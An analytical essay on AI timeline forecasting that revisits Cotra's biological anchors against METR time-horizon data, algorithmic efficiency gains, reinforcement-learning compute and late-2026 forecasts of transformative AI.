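The formula treats every tenfold increase in length as equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a similar assumption using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

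This may account for some of the rapid growth on METR's revised tasks from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't account for the growth after that. If anything, it makes it more surprising that growth didn't slow, because the later models had to improve across the harder part of the range.

### Was the growth a one-time gain?

Patel's other reason for expecting a slowdown may explain the fast progress of 2024 and 2025. When companies began training models to reason, reinforcement learning used only a small share of their computation, so they could scale up reinforcement learning enormously without spending much more in total.

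Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation for pre-training and one for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, more than five times the previous total. The company can therefore scale up reinforcement learning a hundredfold fairly easily, but after that reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computation budget.

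Some models probably came close to this point by 2025. xAI's Grok 4 seems to have used almost as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If the faster growth in time horizons had come only from this change, it should have ended soon afterwards, leaving models less than a year ahead of the older trend. But horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. That counts against a purely one-time gain, though not decisively, because companies were also opening much larger data centres.

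In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggested that companies were getting more out of the computation they already had. He thought the efficiency of a complicated program depends less on brilliant ideas than on how many silly mistakes its developers have removed. His example was a story about the first training run for GPT-4, in which the software added many small values using 16-bit numbers, which have too few digits for large sums. In this format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so adding 1 another million times wouldn't change the total. Fixing a bug like this might improve training more than longer tasks set it back.

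Goedecke also thought that models might have become more persistent without becoming much more intelligent. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves. According to Goedecke, the models often noticed how many moves they would need and declined to write them out, although they could easily have written a program to do it. Practice on long tasks might teach a model to keep going, which could take far less data than learning a new field. This would resemble Cotra's example of an agent that needs many lessons in how to move but very few in which direction to go.

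Goedecke's ideas are plausible, but he offers no measurements of how much any of them contributed. He also warns that progress might have slowed without anyone noticing, because people find it hard to judge a model that is nearly as capable as they are. METR's tests avoid part of this problem by checking whether the work succeeded, but that is possible only for work that can be checked automatically.

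Efficiency gains don't have to be unusually large to explain the trend. Redwood Research points out that steady progress in AI has always come from many separate advances, some of which seemed like breakthroughs to the people who made them. Without those advances, progress would have slowed. The argument about late rewards gives one reason training gets harder as tasks get longer, but a forecast also has to include the improvements that researchers keep making. If they ran out of ideas, the growing difficulty would begin to slow progress.

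AI may now be supplying some of these ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

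### Progress where computers can check the work

Another explanation is that models have improved mostly at long tasks with early feedback, such as programming projects in which automatic tests check each part.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability. The three that had sped up mostly involved programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and where companies had concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which has models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be confident. One possible reason for the difference is that companies hadn't focused on training models in that way.

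METR's trend is based on tasks that resemble the models' training more closely than most work does. METR needs tasks that it can score automatically, and companies can train models on any task that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

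Some very large software projects show how far models can get when checking is easy. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000.

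These projects are far longer than the working week that METR reported for the best models in November. But developers get unusually good feedback on a rewrite, because the old program already does what the new one should. They can give both programs the same input and compare the results. They can also translate one part at a time, which makes much of the work a series of shorter tasks that METR wouldn't count as one long task.

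*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports very different results for six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The best result was on analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

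A company might use work that averages 82% as a first draft. But a model that can help translate half a million lines of code in 11 days still can't reliably write a research report to a professional standard, so the number of hours a task takes people can't be the main reason it manages one and not the other. Software can check whether the translation is correct, while judging a report takes a reader who can tell an important finding from a trivial one.

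Relying on human readers makes feedback expensive but doesn't necessarily delay it. Epoch's staff could grade a report as soon as the model finished it, and a company could train a reward model on their grades. The weak results are therefore better evidence that models need good judges than that they need to practise for months or years. A choice of research direction is harder to grade quickly, because even an expert may not know for years whether it was good.

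## How much do these estimates change the forecast date?

If AI can learn to choose good research directions only from results that take years to arrive, training it will need far more computation. How long that delays transformative AI depends on how quickly companies' computing budgets grow and their training methods improve.

### The anchors and their probabilities

Cotra gave six estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and assigned each a probability of being roughly right.

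| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The model learns almost as efficiently as a growing person | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Only a genome's worth of parameters needs late feedback | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
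| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as animal nervous systems performed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

(The summary by Epoch AI gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, the reverse of the figures in the draft's third part.)

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs by age 32. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" as she put it, for three reasons. AI systems already needed much more experience than people do, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics that a model would have to learn, and human technologies often cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

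She then ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and gave less weight to anything below 10^27. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, and she thought some company would already have paid for a slightly larger run if it could transform the economy. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and helps explain why its median ended up at 10^28 rather than 10^27.

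The anchors below the medium horizon have a combined probability of 35%, and so do the possibilities above it. The overall median is therefore close to the medium-horizon figure.

### From computation to a date

Companies can afford a training run once

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required

Cotra projected each of these quantities separately:

- **Spending:** The most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.
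- **Hardware:** A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. This doubles every two and a half years, up to a limit of 10^24.
- **Algorithms:** Better methods halve the required computation every two to three and a half years. The total saving by 2100 is at most 100-fold for the two cheapest anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000-fold for long horizons and 100,000-fold for evolution.

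For the medium-horizon anchor, these assumptions make 4 × 10^26 FLOP affordable in 2025 and about 5 × 10^30 in 2040. By then, better algorithms have reduced the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 and can't reduce it further. Higher spending and better hardware close the remaining gap in about four years, so the training run becomes affordable around 2044.

Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She gave a 10% chance that the computation required would exceed every anchor, and assumed that in that case transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century. Epoch AI notes that she thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might cause delays, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably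 have found other routes by then.

### How many years is an order of magnitude?

If effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grows at a steady rate, the delay between two anchors is

years = log(larger requirement / smaller requirement) / log(yearly growth)

The evolution anchor is 10^10 times the short-horizon anchor. In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. Closing the gap would take 18 years at the expected rate (10 / log10 3.6) and a little under ten years at the actual rate (10 / log10 10.7).

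The table shows when each median becomes affordable. The two steady-growth columns start from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The other column uses Cotra's assumptions, including her limits, with a US economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows 3% a year.

| Anchor | Cotra's assumptions | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2034 | 2028 |
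| Genome | 2042 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates under Cotra's assumptions are approximate because the calculation stops each trend abruptly at its limit. According to *examining evolution as an upper bound for agi timelines*, her full model reaches a 50% chance by about 2060 for every anchor except evolution, which reaches it around 2090.

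Moving from a short to a long horizon delays the forecast by seven years at the fastest rate but by 27 under Cotra's assumptions. Most of this difference comes from her limits on growth. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in the early 2040s, and after that each further order of magnitude takes more than seven years. The choice of horizon therefore matters much more if growth slows before companies reach the right anchor.

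For example, effective computation might grow 10.7-fold a year until 2030, then only threefold a year as computing budgets stop growing and only algorithms improve. The long-horizon median would then become affordable in 2040 instead of 2035, and the evolution median in 2046 instead of 2037.

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* used the anchors to judge which dates would be surprising. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He found it hard to imagine companies having enough computation by 2036 if long-horizon tasks turned out to be important. At 10.7-fold growth, companies would just have enough, but they would still need suitable training environments.

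### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a model could do less and still be transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up the development of better ones.

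Shorter horizons came second on her list. She still hadn't seen evidence that a model could learn, with little compute, skills that take people a long time to master. But she now thought the first transformative models might not need that ability, because AI research consists largely of programming. Models can learn programming from huge amounts of existing code, and it suits short-horizon training better than most sciences do.

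She also gave explicit weight to a language model roughly the size of the brain with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had used an average of 32 seconds, so the shorter horizon cuts the computation 32-fold and saves about two years and eight months at 3.6-fold annual growth. Correcting her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which was almost ten times too low, saves just under two more years. Neither change alone could have moved the median by a decade, so much of the shift must have come from giving more probability to training that needs less computation and from expecting faster investment and research.

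### Was algorithmic progress the main mistake?

In his retrospective, Alexander blames the late forecast mainly on a different part of the model. He cites John Crox, who compared forecasts by Cotra and a later researcher, Tom Davidson, with Epoch's data. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. The amount of computation also grew somewhat faster than she expected, by a factor of 3.6 a year. Together these give growth of about 10.7-fold a year.

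The arithmetic supports Alexander's view. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the medium-horizon anchor unchanged, the faster growth also moves the forecast date from 2041 to 2031.

Cotra based her estimate on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't optimise directly for a task that no model could yet do. This adjustment made the error worse because, as Alexander explains, efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the forecast.

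Her limits look even further off than her rates. A threefold gain each year from 2020 to 2026 compounds to a 729-fold gain. That already far exceeds the 100-fold saving she allowed the short-horizon anchor for the whole century, and it is close to the 1,000-fold limit for medium horizons.

Growth rates can move the forecast date substantially even when the anchors stay fixed, as an earlier comparison shows. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the predictions of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. They also predicted that the largest run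 by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimates had already passed that by 2023.

The evidence is weaker for Alexander's claim that the anchors hardly mattered. He is right that dropping all but the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median requirement, because the other anchors balance each other out. But shifting probability in only one direction removes that balance. Putting all the probability on short horizons would bring the forecast date forward by about six years at 3.6-fold growth and three years at 10.7-fold growth.

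It is also too early to say that the anchors were right, because nobody has built transformative AI. A forecast can be too late because methods improved faster than expected, because the task always needed less computation than the forecast assumed, or both. Alexander mentions that Crox's correction of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, but we can't use that date to tell these explanations apart until it arrives. Davidson's model also lets AI speed up its own development, which Cotra's doesn't, and that addition had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

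The two explanations also overlap. Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so if researchers later find a way to replace a year's wait with feedback after an hour, the saving counts as algorithmic progress in her model. Some of the progress that Alexander attributes to algorithms may therefore be horizon reduction. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It also makes 10.7 a less reliable guide to the next decade, because that figure is an average over a period in which the growth rate changed.

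### Where current models fall

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many used far less and that people often overestimate the figure, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

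This is less than the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Cotra expected the largest run to use in 2025. If Anthropic's models are typical, rapid progress since 2020 can't have come from unexpectedly large training runs. That strengthens Alexander's case that it came from better methods, but it is equally consistent with the anchors having been too high.

To place these models among the anchors, we have to estimate how much computation the methods of 2020 would have needed to match them. The lower estimate of algorithmic progress is the threefold yearly gain in Alexander's retrospective. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about sixfold. Over six years, the two rates give:

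10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^28 FLOP

10^26 × 6^6 ≈ 5 × 10^30 FLOP

For most of these models, 10^26 FLOP is an upper limit, so both results are also upper limits if the rates are right. The result for a model that used only 10^25 FLOP would be a tenth as large.

The rates themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI compares how fast AI abilities improve with how much training computation the models used, and attributes whatever the extra computation doesn't explain to better software. If outsiders increasingly overestimated the computation behind recent models, they would have credited too little of the progress to software. The true rate could then be above sixfold.

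The rate also differs between abilities. A new method may save a lot of computation in mathematics and very little in writing research reports. Some abilities of current models may have been impossible to produce with 2020 methods at any scale, in which case they have no equivalent in 2020 FLOP. *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), by three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, calls the idea that one number for training computation determines ability "increasingly fraught".

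With those reservations, the table shows how far each median is above the two limits.

| Anchor | Multiple of 5 × 10^30 FLOP | Multiple of 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Short horizon | 2 | 140 |
| Genome | 640 | 41,000 |
| Medium horizon | 6,400 | 410,000 |
| Long horizon | 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| Evolution | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Models trained with close to 10^26 FLOP have passed the lifetime anchor's median at either rate, yet economic growth hasn't increased tenfold. This is only moderate evidence against the anchor, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values and companies may need years to put a sufficiently capable model to work throughout the economy.

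The short-horizon anchor can soon be tested in a similar way. At 10.7-fold growth per year, even the larger, 140-fold gap would close in about two years. If models trained with well over 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms could do most of the work in AI research, the higher anchors would have been too high. If they still couldn't, it would become more likely that early feedback isn't enough.

The performance of current models doesn't yet rule out the long-horizon or evolution anchors. It shows how much AI can do with less than a ten-millionth of the computation in the long-horizon estimate, but the anchors concern abilities these models still lack. An AI that met Cotra's definition of transformative AI within the next three years would be strong evidence against both anchors, because at 10.7-fold growth its training would still fall far short of 10^38 FLOP in 2020 terms.

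### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with brains and evolution, because they can extrapolate from what AI systems already do. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will become so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. To estimate how much effective computation this takes, the group uses METR's time horizons, the revenue of AI companies, and how much AI already speeds up their programmers, with the most weight on the speed-up. One of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that nothing except technical difficulty slows progress.

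In a simpler model that Thomas Kwa of METR published in February 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks within two or three years.

Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound important, but their recent forecasts have been more accurate than those of many of their critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their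 accuracy over 18 months is only modest evidence about their forecasts of abilities that no system has yet shown.

Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Two days later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

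Legg's and Erdil's forecasts differ partly because the two are predicting different things, since an AI can have a person's general abilities long before AI has taken over every job. But at 10.7-fold growth, companies' training runs would exceed even the evolution anchor around 2037. A median of 2040 therefore fits Cotra's anchors only if growth slows before then, or if full automation also requires something besides training computation, such as robots and factories.
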